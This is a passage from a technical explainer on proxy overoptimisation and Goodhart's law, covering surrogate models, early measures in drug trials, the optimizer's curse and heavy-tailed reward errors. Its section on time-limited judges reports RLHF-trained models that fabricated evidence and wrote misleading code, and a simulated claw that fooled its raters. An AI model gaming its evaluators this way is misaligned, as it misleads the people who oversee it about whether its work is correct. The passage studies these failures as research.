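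Loss of information does not cause overoptimisation by itself. Suppose valid proofs are worth 1, convincing fakes are worth 0, and the proxy cannot distinguish them. Under the starting policy, 70% of these outputs are valid, and the proxy gives all of them a score of 0.7. Best-of-n and the exact solution to reinforcement learning both select by score alone, so neither changes the proportion of fakes among these outputs, and their average true value stays at 0.7. If the proxy scores every group of outputs it cannot distinguish at that group's average true value under the starting policy, the optimised policy's average true value equals its average proxy score, and the two rise together.

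A fall in true value requires a further cause, such as the proxy scoring some classes higher than they deserve, as the word-counting proxy does with 600-word answers, or training raising the share of fakes within a class. Wang and colleagues argue that faking takes less computation than doing the work, which could explain the second cause. Their hypothesis could then yield a prediction of its own, that among outputs the proxy scores equally, the share of fakes should grow during training, fastest on the problems where honest work is hardest. An experimenter could test this on mathematics problems with known answers by sorting a policy's solutions by proxy score and counting the wrong ones at each level as training proceeds. To distinguish the hypothesis from ordinary overrating, the experimenter would also have to show that the growth does not come from new kinds of output that the proxy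 had always scored too highly.

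## What goes wrong when checking a candidate is slow or expensive?

The gold reward models and answer keys in those experiments made outputs quick and cheap to check. Most true objectives take far more time and money to check. To test a protein design, somebody has to synthesise the protein, and to learn whether a drug prolongs life, doctors have to follow hundreds of patients for months. Human judgement also costs more when each judgement takes longer. Paul Christiano and colleagues estimated in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or 3.6 seconds each, and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At ten minutes each, 5,000 judgements would take 833 hours and cost about $6,000 at the same wage.

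Developers economise in three main ways, and each brings its own error:

- They check fewer candidates and train a surrogate, a cheap stand-in for the full evaluation, to predict the rest. The surrogate may be badly wrong about candidates unlike any that somebody has checked.
- They replace the full check with a shorter or cruder one, which may measure something else.
- They give the judge little time or information, so that the judge rewards whatever looks right.

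### Choosing which candidates to check

Bayesian optimisation is a standard way to spend a small number of expensive checks. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate to the results so far. For each unchecked candidate, it gives a prediction and a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is.
2. Score the candidates by a rule that favours both high predictions and high uncertainty. A simple rule adds the standard deviation to the prediction.
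3. Check the candidate with the highest score against the true objective.
4. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and start again. When the budget runs out, keep the best candidate checked.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats similar candidates as having correlated values. Suppose a chemist wants the temperature that gives the highest yield, and each experiment takes a day. Before any experiment, the surrogate predicts a yield of 50% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In this surrogate, the yields at temperatures t and t′ have a correlation of exp(−(t − t′)²/(2·20²)), so yields at temperatures 20 degrees apart have a correlation of 0.61. Let K be the table of correlations between the yields at the tested temperatures, k the list of their correlations with the yield at a new temperature, and y the measured yields. If the measurements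 are exact, the surrogate predicts 50 + kᵀK⁻¹(y − 50) at the new temperature, with a standard deviation of 20·√(1 − kᵀK⁻¹k).

The first two experiments gave 40% at 60°C and 60% at 100°C. The chemist then considers four temperatures.

| Temperature | Prediction | Standard deviation | Score | Score after a test at 120°C gives 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 50.0 | 11.9 | 61.9 | 66.0 |
| 100°C (tested) | 60.0 | 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
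| 120°C | 56.9 | 15.8 | 72.7 | 40.0 |
| 140°C | 51.6 | 19.8 | 71.4 | 52.2 |

The rule picks 120°C, where a single experiment gives a yield of only 40%, 17 points below the surrogate's prediction. Refitting also lowers the score at the untested 140°C, so the next experiment is at 80°C. Because the rule sends experiments where the surrogate's predictions are optimistic, it tends to find overestimates before anybody relies on them. The chemist also ends up with a measured yield for the chosen temperature.

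The method still depends on the assumed correlation. If the true yield has a narrow peak or a sudden drop between two tested temperatures, the surrogate will miss it and give too small a standard deviation. The method also becomes harder to use as the number of adjustable features grows. With ten possible settings for each of 60 features, there are 10^60 candidates, and a few hundred checks leave nearly all of them untested.

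### Optimising a surrogate without further checks

Sometimes new checks are too slow, costly or dangerous to run during the search. Offline optimisation instead works from a fixed set of past results. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version. A neural network learns from the data to predict a design's value, and the search then changes the design in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the prediction.

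Without new results to correct the network's overestimates, the search can keep moving toward designs that the network overrates. Good designs often occupy a thin region of the design space, so most changes to one produce a design that performs badly or is invalid. The training data contains no such designs, so training does not prevent the network from rating some of them highly.

Trabucco and colleagues compared methods on seven tasks, five of which are in the table. Each method proposed 128 designs per task, and the experimenters then computed their true values. The last two columns give the median of the 128 designs, which shows how good a typical proposal was.

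| Task | Best design in the data | Plain search, best of 128 | Plain search, median | Conservative model, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Body of a dog-like robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 1.035 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| DNA sequence that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 | 0.497 |

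The ant-like robot has 60 adjustable features, and the surrogate learned from 25,009 designs. Even so, the best of the 128 proposals was only about half as good as the best design already in the data. On the hopping robot, the typical proposal was nearly worthless, and the final result was good only because checking all 128 at the end turned up one good design. A user who could run only one check would have ended up with a much worse design.

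Plain search did well on the last two tasks. The DNA sequences are only eight letters long, so there are just 65,536 of them and the search cannot go far from familiar cases. The superconductor result is weaker evidence because the benchmark's true values come from another learned model, a random forest, rather than laboratory measurements.

Bayesian optimisation also loses its protection when it can't get new results. When designing a fluorescent protein, it scored 0.254 on average, compared with 0.789 for the best protein in the data. It did beat the best design in the data for the ant-like robot, so the damage depends on the task.

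The conservative objective model in the last column is Trabucco and colleagues' remedy. During training, they repeatedly start from a design in the data, take 50 search steps on the current surrogate and see where the search ends up. They then lower the surrogate's predictions there and raise its predictions on the data. The quantity they minimise is

½ × (mean squared error on the data) + α × (mean prediction where the search ends − mean prediction on the data)

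If α is large enough and the functions meet further smoothness assumptions, the surrogate's average prediction at the designs the search reaches is no higher than their average true value. The forum post on bounding Goodhart's law similarly recommended a proxy that errs on the low side. But if α is too large, the search never leaves the known designs. The table shows this drawback on the superconductor and DNA tasks, where the ordinary surrogate's high predictions were mostly justified and the conservative model's typical proposals were worse than those from plain search. On the three robot tasks, the conservative model's typical proposals were much better.

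Conservative training also made it less important to stop the search at the right moment. With an ordinary surrogate, the true value rose and then fell as the search continued, as it did with reward models. An experimenter who can compute the true value can stop at the peak, but a user working offline cannot tell when the search has reached it.

*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) objects that remedies of this type define unfamiliar designs by where one particular search goes, which may leave out much of the space. Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, call the exploitation of a surrogate's errors "objective hacking". Their review separates methods that make the surrogate more accurate on unfamiliar designs from methods that learn to generate promising designs. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*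 (2026) approaches the problem through ranking, which makes sense because a search depends more on the surrogate ordering designs correctly than on the exact values it predicts.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) emphasises a more basic difficulty, which is that the data may include few designs from the region where the best ones are. Penalising unfamiliar designs reduces the risk of choosing a bad one, but it cannot identify which unfamiliar designs are good. That requires more data or reliable knowledge about the problem.

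A reward model that developers train once and then optimise against is also a fixed surrogate. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, that is closer to Bayesian optimisation. As the policy improved, the system kept requesting human comparisons between pairs of video clips, selecting the pairs where its predictions of which clip was better were most uncertain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

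### Using an early sign in place of the outcome

The surrogates described so far predict the result of the full check. People also save time by measuring something that happens earlier instead, and medicine has the best-documented example of how this can fail.

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and the damaged heart may produce extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts why a drug that suppressed these beats seemed likely to save lives. Extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood effectively. A portable recorder can count extra beats in a day, whereas a study of survival takes months and many more patients.

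The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this reasoning on patients who had recently had a heart attack. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to find one that suppressed the extra beats. By March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and doctors had found such a drug for 1,727 of them. The trial randomly assigned these patients, all successes by the early measure, to continue with that drug or take a placebo.

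The trial stopped using encainide and flecainide in 1989 because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months: 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two-thirds of all the deaths.

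A follow-up trial of the third drug also ended early because of higher mortality, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, showed the same reversal and how an early measure can hide it. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Yet among the patients doctors could still measure at week six, severe arrhythmias occurred in only 2 of 24 on lorcainide, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The drug looked effective partly because this count left out the patients who had died.

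Extra beats did go with a higher risk of death, but suppressing them did not help. A badly damaged heart can produce extra beats and can also fail for other reasons, and a drug can suppress the beats without repairing the damage. A drug also has other effects. As an illustration, if having fewer extra beats had by itself cut deaths from 3.5% to 2.5%, the drugs' other effects must have added 5.8 percentage points to reach 8.3%. The heart recordings tracked extra beats, the route by which the drugs might have helped, but did not capture the effects that killed patients.

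In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which an early outcome can validly replace a late one in testing whether a treatment works:

- The treatment affects the early outcome.
- The treatment affects the late outcome.
- The early outcome predicts the late outcome.
- Among patients with the same early outcome, the late outcome does not depend on which treatment they had.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. It requires P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where S is the early outcome, T the late one and Z the treatment. This means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early one. If this had held in the heart trial, patients on the drugs should have died less often than those on placebo, because they had fewer extra beats.

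Testing the fourth condition requires data on late outcomes, so an early measure saves no time for its first user. Later users may save time if their treatments work in the same way. An early measure has better support if, across a set of past trials, the treatments with larger effects on the early outcome also had larger effects on the late one. Even a measure that worked for existing treatments may fail once chemists start selecting compounds that score well on it, because selection favours compounds with a strong effect on the measure, regardless of their other effects.

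The reverse mistake is to generalize too far from a failure. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning from the trial to related drugs and other forms of heart disease without relevant data. Most of the trial's patients had just had a heart attack, at a time when few such patients received treatment to restore blood flow to the heart.

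### Judges who see too little

OpenAI's 2017 experiments also produced the simulated claw that misled its judges by hovering between the camera and the ball. More labels of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because a refitted reward model would only have predicted the judges' preferences more accurately. More time with each clip would probably not have helped much either, since the clips gave few clues to depth. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help judges estimate depth, which made each label more informative without slowing collection.

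Text is harder to fix in this way, because judges often need time to read it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens to judges with a time limit. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used two tasks:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.
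- In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, but they did not supply the training reward. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used either a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because a pilot study had found that people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

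Training led people to approve more of the model's outputs, but it barely increased how often the outputs were correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
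| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up worse than a coin toss. They used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540), so carelessness does not explain the drop. The trained reading model invented evidence more convincingly and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed all of the evaluators' tests even when it was wrong. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

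Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their experiment does not show how much of this came from it. An evaluator with an hour might have caught most of the errors or only a few.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection after examining the code, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The training program had cut the stories so short that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were never given the stories. The policy could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so the main way left to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively. In a re-run of the original set-up, the policy ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

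Chandna and colleagues then restored the full stories for both models, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed around 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The failure to learn was therefore mostly due to the missing text, and the older model or the lack of reasoning may have contributed to the decline.

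Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information deliberately, since people in a hurry cannot check long texts either. That is true of some human judges, but it does not justify hiding the text from the policy. The original paper mentioned neither choice. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming result may be less affected, although about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code.

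Together, the two papers support a narrower conclusion than the original title suggests. A judge who cannot check an answer is most dangerous when the policy cannot find the right one. If honest work is possible and tends to look convincing, even a weak judge may reward it often enough for the policy to improve. Neither paper covers long tasks by AI agents, where a full check can take an expert hours and a hurried judge may read only a plausible final report.

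### Correcting many cheap labels with a few costly ones

Developers don't have to choose between many cheap judgements and a few careful ones. If they collect both kinds of label for a small random sample, they can measure how far the cheap labels are off and correct the rest. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and its basic formula is

corrected average = average cheap label on the large sample + average of (costly label − cheap label) on the small sample

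Suppose a language model judges 10,000 answers and accepts 80% of them. Experts and the model then both judge another 200 answers from the same source. The model accepts 82% of these and the experts accept 70%, which is 12 points lower, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 80 − 12 = 68%. The correction works regardless of why the model accepts too many answers, as long as it overestimates the acceptance rate by the same amount in both samples.

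The precision of the result depends on how often the model's and the experts' labels disagree. Suppose that, of the 200 answers, the model accepts 28 that the experts reject and rejects 4 that they accept. The standard error is then 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the 200 expert labels alone. The experts would have needed to check about 280 answers to match that precision without the model. A million more model labels would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the comparison on those 200 answers.

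Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the idea to the training of language models, where they correct the gradient, the direction in which each training step changes the model. They show that any correction in this family that removes the bias completely has an error that shrinks only as the number of costly labels grows, except when the two kinds of label correlate perfectly. Their alternative accepts some bias in return for less random error. With an unlimited supply of cheap labels, the best weight on the correction is

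a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the bias of the cheap labels, n is the number of costly labels, and S is the variation in the costly labels that the cheap ones cannot explain. The same formula works for a simple average. In the example, B is 0.12 and S is about 0.13, so a is 0.96 and nearly the full correction applies. If B were only 0.01 and S stayed the same, a would be 0.13, because 200 expert labels are too few to measure such a small bias well. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier corrections when human labels are scarce, in experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

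All of this requires the doubly labelled answers to come from the same distribution as the answers being corrected, and optimisation changes that distribution. If the developer uses the language model's verdicts to select or train for better answers, the new answers will tend to include more that the model wrongly approves, so the 12-point correction is probably too small. The programming results of Wen and colleagues suggest how large the change can be. Evaluators approved 30% of the wrong programs before training and 48% afterwards, so a correction measured before training would have missed more than a third of the wrong approvals.

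The average correction also doesn't improve the choice between candidates, because it lowers every score by the same 12 points. Retraining the reward model on labels from the slow or expensive check can change the order, but only by using errors that those labels reveal. In the earlier example with one disastrous candidate among 10,000, a random sample of 200 would include it only 2% of the time.

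In principle, the developer can reuse old labels by weighting each one by q(y)/p(y), which gives more weight to answers that the optimised policy produces more often. This reduces the effective number of labels to roughly n/C, where C is the coverage coefficient introduced earlier. For best-of-N selection without repeated outputs, C = N²/(2N − 1), which is about 32 for best-of-64. The 200 old expert labels would then be worth about 6 new ones, so it is usually better for the experts to label a fresh sample from the current policy.

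## How much does random measurement noise cost?

Even a careful check gives somewhat different results when repeated. A labeller may be tired, a test may happen to contain easy questions, and a laboratory instrument may drift. The simplest model of such noise assumes that the error X is independent of the true value V, so the proxy is as likely to overrate a bad candidate by a given amount as a good one. Real labels and automatic checkers often violate this assumption, but the model shows the effect of chance alone.

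### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose that V and X are normally distributed with mean zero. Among candidates with a score of u, the average true value is then

E[V | U = u] = c·u, where c = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

To derive this, consider V − cU. Its covariance with U is Var(V) − c(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero for this choice of c. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the average of V − cU is still zero given U = u, and the average of V is therefore cu. If V has mean μ and X has mean ν, the formula becomes μ + c(u − μ − ν).

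With equal variances, c is one half. A candidate that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is expected noise.

A developer can estimate c by measuring a set of candidates twice. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals c. But this method can't reveal a bias that both rounds share, because errors that recur look like true value.

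### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the top score favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance, even if the average error over all candidates is zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. That option tends to be worth less than its estimate.

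Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the one with the highest true value. Then

U(w) − V(w) ≥ U(w) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b)

The first step holds because b has the highest true value, and the second because w has the highest estimate. The last quantity is the error in one fixed option, which averages zero, so the winner's average error is zero or more. The proof holds whatever the shape of the noise, and the errors need not be independent.

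Noise inflates the winning option's estimate most when the options are equally good. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that, with normal errors, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise for three equal options, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for 30. If the true values differ a lot, the best option usually has the highest estimate and the bias shrinks, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

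Their remedy is to start with a prior distribution, which describes how the true values vary before anyone measures them, and combine it with each estimate by Bayes' rule. The decision maker then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean, which is its expected true value given the estimates. For normal variables with a prior mean of zero, each posterior mean is the estimate multiplied by its own c. If the prior is right, the posterior means are correct on average for any set of estimates, so choosing the highest one introduces no bias.

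When every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, the correction lowers the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that the curse makes the forecast over-optimistic but doesn't mean that the decision is bad. The correction can change the decision if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, option A scores 2.0 with a noise variance of 0.25, and option B scores 2.4 with a noise variance of 1. Their posterior means are 2.0/1.25 = 1.6 and 2.4/2 = 1.2, so A is the better choice despite its lower score.

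The weak point of this correction is the prior, which may be wrong. If the true values have a variance of 1 but an analyst assumes 4, the analyst would multiply B's score by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and forecast 1.9. Smith and Winkler, like the 2007 paper, use a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from the data. For example, if the scores have a variance of 2 and repeated measurements show a noise variance of 1, the remaining variance of 1 comes from the true values.

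The analyst can also avoid relying on a prior by using one part of the data to choose an option and the rest to estimate its value. Cross-fitting repeats this with the parts swapped. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that cross-fitting performs best when the options are similar, which is when the winner's curse is worst. Mudd and colleagues (2025) address the same bias on platforms that run many online experiments and find that it grows with the sampling noise and with the threshold for selecting a winner.

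### Repeating measurements or testing more candidates

A developer with a fixed number of noisy measurements can spread them over many candidates or measure fewer candidates several times. Suppose that V and X both have a variance of 1, the budget is 1,000 measurements, and new candidates cost nothing. The developer measures m candidates k times each, so mk = 1,000, and chooses the one with the highest average score. The calculation has three steps:

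1. Averaging k independent measurements reduces the noise variance to 1/k, so the average scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/k).
2. Let e be the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's average score is then e·√(1 + 1/k). For 1,000 draws e is 3.24.
3. By the regression formula, the winner's expected true value is its score divided by (1 + 1/k), which gives e/√(1 + 1/k).

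| Candidates (m) | Measurements of each (k) | Expected maximum (e) | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 500 | 2 | 3.04 | 3.72 | 2.48 |
| 250 | 4 | 2.82 | 3.15 | 2.52 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.51 | 2.63 | 2.39 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.25 | 2.30 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.53 |

Repeating measurements helps up to about four per candidate. Going from one to four raises the factor 1/√(1 + 1/k) from 0.71 to 0.89, a gain of 26%, while cutting the candidates from 1,000 to 250 reduces e by only 13%. Going from four to ten raises the factor by another 7% but reduces e by 11%. Two or five measurements work nearly as well as four. Repetition also reduces the amount by which the winner's score overstates its true value, from 2.29 with one measurement to 0.63 with four.

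The best number of repeats depends on the noise. If the noise variance is 0.25, measuring each of the 1,000 candidates once is best. If it is 10, measuring 50 candidates 20 times each gives a true value of 1.84, compared with 0.98 for measuring all 1,000 once.

A developer can do better still by concentrating repeat measurements on the candidates that look best, as a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends. In the example with equal variances, the developer could measure 500 candidates once and then measure the top 50 ten more times, which also uses 1,000 measurements. Measuring all 500 candidates 11 times would give a true value of 2.9 but take 5,500 measurements. The winner of that larger test would be in the first-round top 50 about nine times out of ten, so the two-stage plan gets most of the benefit.

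### Why normal noise never makes optimisation harmful

Noise wastes much of the effort of a search. In the first row of the table, the developer measures 1,000 candidates and gets a true value of 2.29. With exact measurements, 56 candidates would have been enough to reach the same value.

Searching through more candidates still helps. The regression formula is a line with a positive slope, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value. With one measurement per candidate, the winner's true value is about 2.3 with 1,000 candidates and about 3.4 with a million. Adding candidates never lowers the winner's expected true value, whereas the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured eventually fell.

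The same holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The factor exp(U/β) in its exact solution equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, which is exactly what it would be if the developer had optimised V directly with the same β. When both variances are 1, the average true value rises from 0 to 1/β. The noise doubles the KL divergence from 1/(2β²) to 1/β², because half of the divergence now comes from making positive errors more likely.

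### Errors with heavy tails

These results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If errors are normally distributed, fewer than 1% of those above 4 standard deviations also exceed 5. If the probability of exceeding x is instead 1/x³, about half of the errors above 4 also exceed 5, and the same fraction of those above 40 exceed 50.

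*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), a forum post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, models optimisation as keeping only candidates whose score is above a threshold t, and asks what happens to their average true value as t rises. If V and X are independent, the answer depends on which is the more likely source of an extreme score:

- If X has a tail lighter than an exponential, as normal noise does, and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.
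- If X is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed) and V has a tail lighter by more than a linear factor, the average true value returns to that of a random candidate. Thomas and Kwa call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high score. Suppose V and X have densities proportional to exp(−x²) and must add up to a score of 6. The exponents add up to −18 if each contributes 3, but −36 if one contributes everything, so an even split is far more likely. With densities proportional to exp(−√x), an even split gives −3.5 and a single source gives −2.4, so one of the two supplies nearly the whole score. If X has the heavier tail, X is the one that does so.

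For a standard normal V, integration by parts gives an exact formula:

E[V | U > t] = f(t) / P(U > t)

Here f is the density of the scores. The ratio measures how quickly candidates thin out as the threshold rises. With normal noise, it grows roughly in proportion to t, but if large errors follow the 1/x³ pattern, it falls to about 3/t. The table compares normal noise with heavy-tailed noise from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Both have a variance of 3.

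| Score threshold | Average true value, normal noise | Average true value, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.30 |

At low selection thresholds, heavy-tailed noise does less harm than normal noise with the same variance because most of its errors are smaller. Above a threshold of about 3, however, stricter selection makes the result worse. About one candidate in 900 passes a threshold of 10, so an ordinary search over a few thousand candidates would reach the harmful range.

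If the noise X is independent of true value, a candidate with true value v passes the threshold t with probability P(X > t − v). This probability never falls as v rises, so selection can't favour worse candidates over better ones. The average true value of the selected candidates therefore never drops below that of a random candidate, although stricter selection can lose an earlier gain.

A commenter on the post suggested averaging many independent evaluations to smooth out heavy tails. With the 1/x³ pattern, averaging three measurements makes a given extreme error only about nine times rarer and leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. Taking the median of the three works better, because it has an extreme error only if at least two of them do, in the same direction. If each measurement has a 0.1% chance of an extreme overestimate, the median's chance is about 0.0003%. The commenter also doubted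 that independent evaluations are available, since people rating the same thing tend to make related mistakes.

### Heavy tails under a KL limit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can't guarantee a good outcome when errors have heavy tails. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

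The proof constructs a policy that usually behaves normally but occasionally produces an output with a huge error. To raise the average error by at least c, the policy produces errors above t with probability c/t. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the original probability of such an error. For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

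Under the 1/x³ pattern, errors above 1,000 originally occur once in a billion outputs. With c = 10, raising their frequency to 1% takes only 0.15 nats. Aiming for errors above a million gives the same gain in average score and takes about 0.0003 nats. If the errors are independent of V, the average true value doesn't change. By contrast, raising the average of a standard normal error by 10 takes at least 50 nats.

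Kwa and colleagues extended this result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If V has a light tail, a KL divergence near zero also keeps the average true value near its starting level, no matter how high the proxy score goes. This part of the argument doesn't require V and X to be independent. The favourable result, that true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, requires V and X to be independent and light-tailed, and V to have no upper limit.

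The proof shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Reinforcement learning may never come across an error that occurs once in a billion outputs. Kwa and colleagues think that, under an ordinary KL penalty, training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, which may still raise true value. They think failure is likely when developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed value, but their argument for this is informal.

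A bounded reward would prevent this failure, but it can introduce another error if true value itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose designers cap large gains and losses in the reward, which leaves the system with no incentive to account for them.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous, but Kwa and colleagues give this result less weight because nobody would start training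 from a policy that writes random tokens.

Random samples contain few extreme cases, so the researchers also used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary texts, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Ordinary selection of high-scoring outputs would raise the average far more at the same KL divergence.

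The evidence therefore favours light tails, but only within the range tested. A sample of 16,000 texts gives almost no information about errors that occur once in a million, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of U instead of X. A light-tailed U usually implies a light-tailed X, although the two can differ if large errors cancel large true values. Both models are small by current standards, and the result may not hold for other kinds of reward.

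### When the error depends on the true value

For most real proxies, it is hard to defend the assumption that errors are independent of true value. Thomas and Kwa point out that complicated plans are likely to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to judge. Errors can also depend on the type of candidate, as when a proxy fails on outputs unlike those it learned from. Thomas and Kwa replied to critics that they had assumed independence deliberately, to show that optimisation can fail even when errors are unrelated to true value. That is a fair defence of the heavy-tail result, but it doesn't make the reassuring result for light tails any more reliable.

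Selecting candidates with high scores can give worse results than choosing at random, even if the evaluator is unbiased and its errors have light tails. Suppose that half the candidates have a true value of 1 and half have −1. The errors are normal and average zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for the good candidates and 2 for the bad ones. A random choice has an average true value of 0. Among candidates that score above 1, the average is 0.52. It falls to 0 above a score of 3 and to −0.95 above 5, because nearly all the candidates that score above 5 are bad ones with large positive errors.

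Kwa and colleagues give another counterexample, in which reducing the errors makes the outcome worse. The true value V is standard normal. The proxy scores candidates exactly if V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and adds normal noise with a variance of 4 if V is inside it. If every candidate had this noise, the average true value of the selected candidates would grow without limit as selection became stricter. With exact scores for the best candidates, the average instead approaches a limit and further optimisation soon stops helping, because mediocre candidates with large errors crowd out the best ones. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because within the noisy range, candidates with a higher V are still more likely to be selected.

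El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising too hard is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption of independence in two particular cases. In the first, V and X are jointly normal and V has the larger variance. The average true value above a high threshold t is approximately

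t·(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X))

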